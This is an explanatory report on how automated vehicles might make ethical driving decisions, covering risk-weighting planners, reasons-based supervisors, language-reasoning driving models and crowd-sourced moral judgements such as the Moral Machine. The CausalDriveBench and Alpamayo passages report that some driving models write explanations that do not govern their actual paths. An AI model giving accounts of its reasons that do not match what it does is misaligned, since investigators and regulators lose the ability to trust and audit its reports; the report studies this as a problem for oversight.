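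The real planner uses the greatest harm for *M*, which can reverse the result. Suppose the risks are in thousandths. Under A the car passes slowly but close, with a 1% chance of a collision that would do a harm of 0.5. Under B it passes faster and further away, with a 0.5% chance of a harm of 0.8. The cyclist's risks are still 5 and 4, but the worst-off principle now favours A because a collision would be less harmful. Even with equal weights, this principle has much more influence than the others, because the harms differ by 0.3, while the average risks differ by only 0.0005 and the equality terms by 0.003. Raising harm to a power is meant to compensate for the missing probabilities, but even the tenth power leaves a difference of about 0.1.

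### What happened in the simulations

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenes from several countries, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted each principle equally, the selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard planner did not consider risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

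Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under these two planners, but other people's risk was clearly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car, in which those road users gained more than the car lost. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by the Munich institute for AI ethics (IEAI), also reports that a selfish planner exposes cyclists to more danger than an ethical one.

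Vulnerable road users still bore the most risk, because the same collision hurts them more. The planner therefore fell short of the recommendation to give them the same protection as others, at least with equal weights. The harm in the simulated crashes mostly confirmed the risk estimates, except that the total harm to road users other than the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed such discrepancies to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. TUM (2023), the university's press office, announced that road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR would follow.

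### Teaching a planner to limit risk

The Munich planner scores trajectories with a hand-written formula. Li and Okhrin's planner, which learns by trial and error, uses nearly the same formula in training but leaves out the responsibility term. The formula adds up terms for total risk, equality and priority for the worst-off, and the result must stay below a limit. Li and Okhrin trained the planner for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, then tested it on 75 scenes not used in training. Because dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, the training program replayed them more often than ordinary driving.

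With the strictest limit, the average risks in the test were:

| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the reduction in risk to other people came from considering risk at all. The selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the car, cut their risk by three quarters, probably because avoiding a collision protects both parties. Considering everyone's risk reduced it by a further 28% or so, but this difference is uncertain because the results varied so much between scenes.

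Li and Okhrin's conclusion that protecting others also protects the car held with two of the three limits they tried. With the loosest, the selfish planner had the lower risk to the car, at 0.025 against 0.031 for the ethical one. The ethical formula was also not enough on its own, because a planner can fail to learn to follow it. When the researchers removed the extra replay of dangerous moments, the version trained on everyone's risk put others in slightly more danger than the selfish version did, at 0.165 against 0.154 with the strictest limit.

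One test scene resembled the case of the car behind the cyclist, but slow traffic filled the opposite lane. The standard planner and two stripped-down versions of the ethical planner tried to squeeze past with a small gap. The full version stayed behind, and the risk to others never rose above 0.1. The risk formula gave cyclists no special weight, though the reward for good driving penalised hitting a cyclist or pedestrian more heavily than hitting a vehicle. The test was easier than driving on a real road because the planner had perfect information about nearby traffic, and the risk calculation used the recorded future movements of cyclists and pedestrians, with some random noise, instead of predicting them.

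### Risk from the other person's position

An automated car may calculate a low risk for a manoeuvre that surprises other road users. Suppose it overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car calculates a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver did not know the car was coming and might accelerate or change lanes.

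Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating all risks from the car's own viewpoint. Their planner also estimates how uncertain each of the other road users is about what the car will do next. Their point about uncertainty is a good one, but their claim that the Munich planner also ignores differences in severity seems unfair, since its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values.

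One study tested three versions of a planner in 683 simulated scenes, mostly at T-junctions. The first minimised risk to the car, the second minimised risk to everyone else, and the third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the first version, the averaging version accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk to the car and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one scene, the car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle when using the first version, but waited for the vehicle to pass when using the averaging version. Overall, averaging caused little delay, and the average distance travelled differed by no more than 2% in each type of scene.

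The version that considered only other people did worst. It put the car in much more danger than averaging did, without making others consistently safer. This is evidence that a considerate car does not have to sacrifice its occupants. But the percentages come from the planner's own risk estimates, not from crash counts. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the uncertainty about other road users by hand because models that predict it are still at an early stage.

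### How much the harm estimates can bear

All these planners depend on estimates of harm, but the car has little information about the people it might hit. According to the 2021 paper, it can't detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit, or whether they are wearing seat belts. The Munich formula counts a full bus as one road user, the same as a lone cyclist. The car can also estimate its own risk more fully than other people's. It can add up its possible collisions with everyone nearby, but for a cyclist it calculates only the risk of being hit by the car itself, even if a lorry is close behind.

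Errors of this kind can change the decision. If the model has doubled the cyclist's harm in the earlier example, the true risks to the occupant and the cyclist are 1 and 2.5 under A, and 3 and 2 under B. With equal weights, the cost is then 5.75 for A and 6.5 for B. The car should have taken A, but it took B, which put the occupant at more risk and reduced the cyclist's risk by only half as much as the car had calculated.

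Geisslinger and colleagues reply that a car's information will always be limited and that this should not stop engineers from starting. They also note that bias in the risk model automatically affects the planner's ethical decisions. They are right in one respect, because a planner that leaves out harm is still making an estimate when it treats hitting a cyclist the same as hitting a lorry. Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions by type of object is safer when the estimates are poor, but a designer can't use it to decide how to divide the space between a cyclist and a lorry.

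### Who chooses the weights

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticizes the Munich planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, it objects that some of the principles have been taken out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. The two trajectories above show such a conflict. Adding the principles together does not resolve the disagreement between someone who cares about the total risk and someone who cares about the worst-off, because whoever sets the weights decides which view prevails.

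The Munich group replies that the number is at least visible. After an accident, an investigator can read the calculation and see which principle determined the vehicle's choice, which is much harder with a planner that learned its behaviour from data. The group gives no final values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk, and says that society should agree on them. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) ran a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment to derive weights from people's preferences.

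The 2021 paper also leaves open whether everyone must use the same weights. One proposal is an "ethical knob" that would let owners choose a setting between altruist and egoist, perhaps with a higher insurance premium for a selfish one. Others argue for a single mandatory setting because it would serve society better. The case for a mandatory setting is stronger, since a cyclist bears the consequences of the owner's choice but has no say in it. A selfish setting would probably also conflict with the EU rule that a vehicle may not rank people outside it below its occupants.

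Weights are hard to understand even when they are visible. Few people could guess that the car's decision in the example changes when the weight on total risk passes 8, or that equal weights can let the harm term outweigh the rest. A regulator who wants an informed public decision would do better to publish what the car does in typical situations, and the resulting risks for each person, than to publish the weights alone.

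### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The responsibility principle is the most contentious part of the Munich planner. The planner assigns each road user a value *r* between 0 and just under 1, then multiplies that person's risk by 1 − *r* before adding it to the total. People who break a traffic rule get a higher *r*, and the planner checks for violations by calculating the area each person could lawfully reach. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small *r* even if they do nothing wrong, because the mass and speed of their vehicles bring danger to the road. The value can also reflect who had room to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash.

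The researchers think it is fair for people who create a danger to bear more of it. Part of the aim is to discourage abuse, because some pedestrians may deliberately step out in front of automated cars if they know the cars always stop.

However, a small fault can greatly reduce someone's protection. With a weight of 6 on total risk and 1 on the other principles, the car in the earlier example chooses trajectory B, because its weighted sum is 26, against 27 for A. Now suppose the cyclist has drifted over a lane marking, a fault for which a police officer might not even issue a warning, and the planner sets *r* at 0.4. If it averages the discount in the same way as the total, the cyclist's risk counts as 3 under A and 2.4 under B. The weighted sums become 21 for A and 21.2 for B, so the car switches to A. This raises the cyclist's real risk from 4 to 5, making the same injury 25% more likely.

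Geisslinger and colleagues have partial replies. Since *r* never reaches 1, the car always gives some weight to the risk of the person at fault, and it never gains by raising that risk for its own sake. They leave for later research how *r* should depend on the type and severity of the violation. They also concede that a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker. A child who runs into the road would raise the same problem, and the planner deliberately ignores age.

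The argument about abuse supports a discount only for people who know about the discount and could have acted otherwise, and a car cannot check either condition. A designer could set *r* to zero for anyone on foot or on a bicycle and keep it for motor vehicles, where the case for a discount rests on the danger they bring to others. This would lose some deterrence, but pedestrians already have a strong reason not to step in front of a car that might not stop in time.

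## Responding to the reasons people would give

A driver who sees a cyclist drift over a lane marking can often tell why. The cyclist may be avoiding a pothole, looking at a phone or getting ready to turn, and a good driver responds differently to each. The Munich planner detects the drift but not the reason for it. People who want vehicles to respond to reasons think the differences between such reasons are much of what makes driving hard, and that neither a rule nor a risk formula can capture them.

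Their case is strongest when a rule stops serving its purpose. Authorities paint a double line where passing is dangerous, usually because drivers can't see far enough ahead. If half a kilometre of empty road is visible from behind the cyclist, crossing the line creates little of that danger, and a good driver knows this. A programmer could write an exception for an empty lane, but it would be wrong if a tractor were waiting to pull out of a field, or if the cyclist were looking over a shoulder to turn across the road. An exception for the tractor would be wrong if its driver were waving the car past. A person who understands what the line is for can deal with all these cases and with others that nobody has thought of.

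### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the main theory of this view in 2018. They wanted to define meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine could kill civilians and leave nobody responsible. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of drivers in partly automated cars, summarises the theory's two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires responsibility for that behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system well enough to answer for it.

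A driverless shuttle could meet both conditions if it responded to the right considerations and someone at the company could be held responsible for what it did.

Tracking depends on what the vehicle would do if the facts were different. Suppose a car stays behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches. If the car would have passed had the oncoming lane been empty, it is tracking the danger from the lorry. If it would have stayed behind either way, it isn't, even though it did the right thing this time. An observer can't judge tracking from a single trip and has to vary the facts one by one.

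The relevant people include lawmakers, designers and other road users as well as those in the car. Under the theory, only reasons that would justify an action count, so a passenger's wish to scare the cyclist is excluded. But the theory does not specify which reasons matter in a particular manoeuvre or what to do when they conflict.

### What 18 experts said about the cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology put these questions to experts who work on automated vehicles. They approached 35 and interviewed 18. Twelve of those interviewed worked in academia and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, psychology and law.

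The interviews began with open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons:

- regulatory compliance
- social legitimacy
- environmental responsibility
- fairness and equality
- efficiency
- acceptance by users and the public
- adaptation to local norms
- safety
- interaction with other people
- comfort
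- continuous control of the vehicle
- handovers to the driver
- vigilance of the driver and the system

Five of these categories rest on the answers of a single expert. The researchers also placed the reasons on four levels, from the most general to the most immediate:

| Level | What it covers | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Ethical principles and social or legal norms | Follow traffic rules as a duty to society |
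| Strategic | Goals for the whole trip | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to save fuel |
| Tactical | Dealings with other road users | Leave more room where something blocks the view |
| Operational | Moment-to-moment control | Warn the driver clearly and in time before a handover |

The same category can appear on several levels. Regulatory compliance, for example, covers the moral duty to obey the law, driving in a way that others recognise as law-abiding, and recording when another driver runs a red light.

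The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road with a solid double yellow line. The cyclist was riding at half the car's speed and the opposite lane was empty, though no safe passing zone was in view. The car's passenger had an important meeting to get to. The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Some experts also gave an opinion on what the car should do, although the researchers had not asked for one.

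Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly said it would be programmed to obey the law and avoid risk. Many of those who predicted overtaking expected the driver to lose patience, take control and pass the cyclist. Six experts cited in the paper thought the car *should* overtake, while one, the only expert in the legal side of automated driving, thought it should stay behind.

The experts who favoured overtaking said that a car that follows closely for a long time makes the cyclist nervous, frustrates its passengers and holds up the traffic behind, which may tempt other drivers into something worse. The experts also disagreed about traffic law. Some treated obeying it as a moral minimum, while others thought safety or traffic flow could override it. One believed that British law would allow the car to pass a cyclist riding at under 10 mph, and so saw no conflict between overtaking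 and the law. Experts on both sides appealed to safety, one to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another to avoid disrupting traffic, so a rulebook that put safety first would not have settled their disagreement.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews:

1. The vehicle must always put safety first.
2. Where strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the vehicle should do the practical thing, provided safety is fully maintained.
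3. Obeying the law remains the default, but limited departures may be justified when it conflicts with a more important value.

These guidelines fit what most of the experts said, but they help a programmer less than they seem to. Crossing into the opposite lane always carries some risk, so a strict reading of "fully maintained" would rule it out. A looser reading requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the threshold problem that designers of rankings face. The researchers also doubt that a fixed order of reasons can work, yet their first guideline fixes what goes at the top of the order.

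### A supervisor that scores reasons

The same group built software to apply the idea. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, added a supervisor to an ordinary planner. It gives scores between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of three people:

| Person | The score is 1 as long as | After that, it falls with |
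|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the road | Each metre over the centre line |
| Cyclist | The car is more than 8 m away | Each metre closer, and each second after the first 5 at that distance |
| Driver | The car has spent less than 10 s within 12 m of the cyclist | Each further second |

Each score falls along the same kind of curve:

score = exp(−0.2 × excess)

where the excess is the number of metres or seconds past the limit. The cyclist's score is the product of two such curves, one for distance and one for time. The driver's score is 0.82 after 11 seconds close behind the cyclist and 0.37 after 15. The limits come from research on how cyclists and drivers react to close following.

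The supervisor works together with the planner as follows:

1. The planner searches for a path to the destination. Crossing into the opposite lane has a very high cost, so it finds a path that stays in the lane.
2. A controller steers the car along the path and slows it down behind the cyclist.
3. At every time step, the supervisor calculates the three scores.
4. If any score drops below 0.7, it tells the planner to search again.
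5. For the new search, the planner can lower the cost of the opposite lane, which makes a path around the cyclist possible.

In the simulation, the ordinary planner followed the cyclist all the way, slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach the goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new search after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and reached the goal after 18 seconds, with all three scores back at 1.

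The test covered only one scene. The supervisor decides only when to reconsider, and Suryana and colleagues leave open how the planner should choose when reasons conflict. The cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is closer than about 6.2 metres, and a car overtaking on a narrow road has to come closer than that. Read literally, step 4 would then require another search in the middle of the manoeuvre.

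A more serious weakness is that the policymaker's score measures only how far the car is over the line. A car would get the same score on a straight, empty road as on a blind bend, even though the line exists because those situations differ. The researchers acknowledge that a threshold doesn't capture how drivers judge visibility in hilly terrain. The supervisor therefore responds to the policymaker's instruction but not to the reason for it, which is what people object to in fixed rules.

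A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), scores four possible paths for each of the same three people, then combines the scores using a weight for each person. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is uncomfortable because, of the three ways of overtaking, the one with the smallest gap shows the least concern for the cyclist. Small changes in the weights could change which path scores highest.

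To stop designers from ignoring anyone, the researchers multiply the total by a balance factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when one person has no weight. But the factor is the same for all four paths, so it doesn't change which one scores highest unless somebody has been left out, in which case every path scores zero. If a designer gave the cyclist a tiny weight, the factor would lower the total for every path without changing which one is chosen. The person who sets the weights therefore still decides the outcome, as with the Munich planner.

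### Driving models that reason in language

Hand-written scores can represent only the reasons that someone has turned into formulas. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce a short text about the scene and a path for the car, might avoid this limit. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), these models are particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations because training on text and images gives them broad knowledge of the world. A model trained on text about tractors, field entrances and hand signals might not need a separate rule for each.

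*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model fine-tuned on 700,000 video clips, each with a short explanation that links something visible in the scene to a driving decision. At an all-way stop, for example, the model outputs an explanation that it is yielding to two vehicles already in the intersection.

The researchers first compared the reasoning model's planned paths with what the human driver had done in difficult recorded scenes. The best of its six predictions was off by an average of 0.87 metres over six seconds, against 0.99 metres for a model of the same size that produced only a path. They then tested the models in 75 demanding simulated scenes. The reasoning model left the road in 11% of them, against 17% for the model without reasoning. It had close encounters with other road users in 3%, against 4%, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference. When the researchers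 counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was nearly the same for both models. Other road users in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

The model also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention. Each plan took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the explanation. These are good results for getting a car through difficult scenes, but weaker evidence that the car responds to reasons, because a car can match a human driver's path without responding to the same things.

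NVIDIA has since released larger models. One of them, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA reports that its average error was 0.91 metres over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 challenging samples, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier one because the test scenes were different. In August 2026, NVIDIA described the whole Alpamayo family as a platform for building robotaxis and other Level 4 vehicles. According to the trade report *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*, developers are meant to use the models to train smaller ones that run in the car. A smaller model might learn to produce the same driving paths as the larger one without learning its reasoning.

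### Whether reasons change the choice

Researchers can test whether reasons affect such a model's driving by giving it reasons and seeing whether its decision changes, or by changing the reasons it writes and seeing whether its path changes.

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) ran the first test on the cyclist case. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all general-purpose models that were already not the newest. The car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds and the opposite lane was empty. When the instructions included no reasons, none of the models chose to overtake. The researchers then added the 13 categories of reasons from the interviews, told the models to put avoiding physical harm first, and asked them to weigh the rest. GPT-4.1 then overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it also had to reason in steps. The smallest model never overtook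 without step-by-step reasoning, and overtook in at most 11 of 30 runs with it.

So reasons in the instructions do change the decision. Whether they change it for the better is less clear. In a further test, GPT-4.1 had to compare the two options before deciding, and the researchers varied the traffic and the length of the explanation it could write. It chose to overtake in these shares of 30 runs:

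| Situation | Explanation of any length | A few sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite lane empty, nobody behind | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle, 8.5 s from a collision | 93% | 0% |
| Opposite lane empty, a vehicle behind | 40% | 3% |

With unlimited explanations, the model overtook more often when a vehicle was approaching in the opposite lane than when that lane was empty. Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as close agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a road with an empty opposite lane. The answers with unlimited explanations also took 17 to 20 seconds, and the traffic would have changed by then.

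In the largest test, the researchers kept the oncoming vehicle in every scenario and varied five other things in all combinations. In a statistical model fitted to the results, the chance of overtaking rose from 12% when a collision was 1.7 seconds away to 74% when it was 8.5 seconds away, as it should. A vehicle behind also made overtaking more likely, the reverse of its effect in the table above. Saying that the passenger was in a hurry made overtaking less likely, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no clear effect, although several of the experts had named delay as a reason to pass. Asking for a short explanation nearly eliminated overtaking. The length of an explanation is no reason for or against passing a cyclist, so its large effect is evidence against tracking.

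### Whether the stated reasons drive the car

The second test is harder for the models. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) sorted the things visible in recorded city scenes by their effect on the car. A green light may be why the car is moving, a pedestrian beside the crossing would affect the car only after stepping out, and a parked van may have no effect. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about these effects and put them to ten driving models and three general-purpose ones.

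The best model answered 71% of the questions correctly, where guessing would have scored 46%, and four models did worse than guessing. All the models were weakest at explaining what their answer depended on, the ability that tracking requires. How well a model answered had almost no correlation with how accurately it predicted the car's path. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, had the fourth-lowest path error of the 13 models but answered only 37% of the questions correctly. Poor formatting may explain part of such a low score, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong.

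The researchers also replaced the text that two of the models had written with explanations that called for quite different behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same every time, and so did OpenREAD's as long as it had the images. Because they tested a single scene, this shows only that the text can be irrelevant to the path. Still, that is a serious finding for anyone who hopes to learn the car's reasons from its explanations.

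The developers' best reply is that training can tie the text to the path. When NVIDIA's researchers rewarded *Alpamayo-R1* only for good explanations, the explanations improved but matched the path less often, in 53% of cases instead of 62%. After they added a reward for consistency, the two matched in 85% of cases. But the text and the path both come from the same images, so they can agree without either influencing the other. Swapping the text, as Chembu and colleagues did, is the better test, and a regulator could require it on many scenes.

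Defenders can also point out that tracking is a condition on behaviour. A car that slows for the right pedestrians and passes cyclists at the right moments tracks reasons even if its explanations play no part in how it drives. People also brake by reflex and explain it afterwards. This reply works for tracking but makes tracing harder. An investigator who reads the text after a crash would learn what the model wrote, which may have had nothing to do with what the car did, and no engineer could work out the real cause by reading 34 billion parameters.

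### Experts, the public and audits

A car that responded perfectly to the Delft experts' reasons would still be responding to a small and unusual group. Their professions may have shaped their answers, since the only legal expert was also the only one who wanted the car to obey the line. A panel with a few more lawyers or traffic police might have wanted the same. *CARE-Drive* treats overtaking as the correct answer because a clear majority of experts favoured it. In the interview paper, that majority consists of experts who volunteered a view. Suryana and colleagues themselves note that the public expects automated vehicles to comply strictly with the law.

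Experts have an advantage over the public because they know what the vehicles can and can't do. The interviews are also better for finding reasons than for measuring how many people share them. A designer might not have thought of the cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind, and only one expert needs to point it out. Researchers who gather the public's moral judgements try to measure directly how many people would consider that discomfort more important than not crossing the double line.

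The objection about audits is harder to answer. Anyone with a camera can check whether a car crossed a solid line, but checking whether it had a good enough reason means reconstructing what the car could detect and what it would otherwise have done. A car may not even treat similar cases alike. In one version of the *CARE-Drive* test, GPT-4.1 overtook in 15 of 30 identical runs. When the researchers connected it to a driving simulator, they asked it every question twice and carried out the manoeuvre if the answers agreed. This reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it, because two answers can agree by chance.

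Scoring reasons separately makes an audit easier. Suryana and colleagues suggest that an authority could use their scores during approval to see whose reasons a planned path favours, without access to the manufacturer's code. The authority could also infer from the car's choices how much weight it gives each reason. This would show whether a car consistently gives cyclists too little weight, but only for the reasons that are scored.

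For a model that reasons in language, an authority could test behaviour directly by changing one fact at a time, as *CARE-Drive* did. That took 120 combinations with 30 runs each, or 3,600 decisions, for a single stretch of road with one cyclist and one oncoming vehicle. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but the authority still has to choose which facts to vary, and it will tend to choose the ones it has already thought of. The argument for relying on judgement is based on situations that nobody foresaw, which are the hardest to include in a test.

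## Learning from people's moral judgements

An authority that tests a car by changing one fact at a time still has to know which response is right. Philosophers can't settle this, because they have disagreed about moral principles for centuries. Some computer scientists and psychologists want to ask the public instead. People who can't agree on a theory may still agree about a case. Researchers can collect millions of these judgements and program vehicles to follow them.

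Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make the most direct case for learning from people's moral judgements. They argue that nobody can give a programmer the true principles of ethics, so they propose to approximate those principles by combining people's opinions on particular dilemmas. They also cite the idea that pooling many opinions may cancel out individual mistakes, which could make the combined judgement better than any one person's.

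The dilemmas usually come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. In the version for vehicles, the car cannot stop, every option kills somebody, and the respondent chooses who dies. Unlike in the original, a programmer makes the decision long before the crash, and one of the possible victims is often the car's passenger, who may also have bought the car.

### What people approve and what they would buy

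Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, studied people's moral judgements about situations where the passenger is at risk. They ran six online surveys of between 182 and 451 people in the United States and published the results in *Science* in 2016. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

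People were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths. Most people wanted other people's cars to minimize deaths and their own car to protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others.

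Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, as when they require vaccinations for school. But respondents' average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and their median likelihood of buying an automated car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law might increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that prevent many ordinary crashes.

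These were stated intentions about a product that nobody could yet buy, and the researchers warn that attitudes may change. But anyone who wants cars to follow public opinion still has to decide which opinion to follow, because respondents approved of the sacrifice, would not buy a car that made it, and did not want a law to require it.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such judgements comes from a website that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed the site's visitors pictures of an automated car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors chose an outcome, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row, and the site collected 39.61 million decisions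 from 233 countries and territories.

The researchers varied nine things at once:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- legal or illegal crossing
- staying on course or swerving

Because the site combined these factors at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors saved the younger group in about three out of four such choices. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and staying on course were weak.

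Countries differed more in the strength of these preferences than in their direction. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, had a much stronger preference for sparing the young and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

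Some differences were related to social conditions. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they saw more people break rules. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes gave more weight to social status.

The visitors chose to take part and were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues think they resembled the internet users who might buy automated cars first. Pedestrians who will never own a car have at least as much at stake as these buyers. The researchers say policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

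### Turning votes into a decision procedure

The website's original purpose was to describe how people judge. Noothigattu and colleagues used its data to build a system that decides. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, and their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. From each person's answers, estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome.
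3. Average the weights across everyone.
4. In a real dilemma, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest.

The second step assumes that a person's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of deaths or the number of children among them. The probability that the person prefers outcome *X* to outcome *Z* is then

*P* = Φ(score of *X* − score of *Z*)

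where Φ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as *X* pulls ahead. The program looks for the weights that best fit the person's answers.

Suppose three people vote on whether a car should hit three adults or two children. Two of them subtract one point for each death, regardless of age. The third subtracts one point for each adult and three for each child. The average penalty is then one point per adult and one and two thirds points per child. Hitting the adults scores −3 and hitting the children about −3.3, so the car hits the adults, because the third voter's strong preference outweighs the weaker preferences of the two who would have chosen otherwise.

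Such reversals were rare in the real data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This agreement doesn't show that the individual models represented people accurately, and there is reason to doubt it, because each person had made only about 14 comparisons. In a test with artificial voters, even 30 comparisons per voter identified the correct winner only 84% of the time.

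Noothigattu and colleagues would use the system only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle it. Under that condition, much of the model would be unusable in Germany, because the law there forbids weighting by personal characteristics and most of the 20 character types differ in such characteristics. The researchers also question whether gender and profession belong in the data.

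Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a more general problem with averaging. They consider a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences, and give both groups' weights the same overall size so that neither wins by feeling more strongly. One would hope that a minority of 30% gets its way in about 30% of the disputed cases. By their formula, it gets less, and its share shrinks as the groups move further apart:

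| Share of all choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority does worse still if people answer strategically, because the majority can always exaggerate its answers enough to pull the average where it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, meaning that neither would gain by changing its answers. Visitors to a website have little reason to exaggerate, but a drivers' association would have a reason if it knew that the result would control real cars.

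A program could instead pick one person at random for each dilemma and follow that person's preferences. This would give the minority its proportional share of the decisions and remove the reason to exaggerate, but the random choice could lead to different victims in two identical crashes. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), researchers tested several voting rules over series of 100 decisions, using one model per country as the voters. They warn that their results don't show such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

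### Models that score more than outcomes

The Moral Machine describes an outcome mostly by who dies, but people's judgements also depend on what someone was trying to do and whether they followed the rules. In an article from North Carolina State University, the ethicist Veljko Dubljević imagines five terrorists in a car who exploit an automated vehicle's programming to make it kill a pedestrian. A vehicle that only counted casualties would hit the pedestrian to save the five terrorists.

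As an alternative, Dubljević's *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes basing the vehicles' programming on the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model. The model treats a moral judgement as a combination of three evaluations: the character and intentions of the person acting, whether the act follows the rules, and the consequences. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević (2025) use the model to classify the decisions an automated driving system makes.

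*Morality on the road* (2025) tested the model on everyday traffic. The researchers analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, who each read two short stories and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent is rushing a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. Versions of the story differ in whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash.

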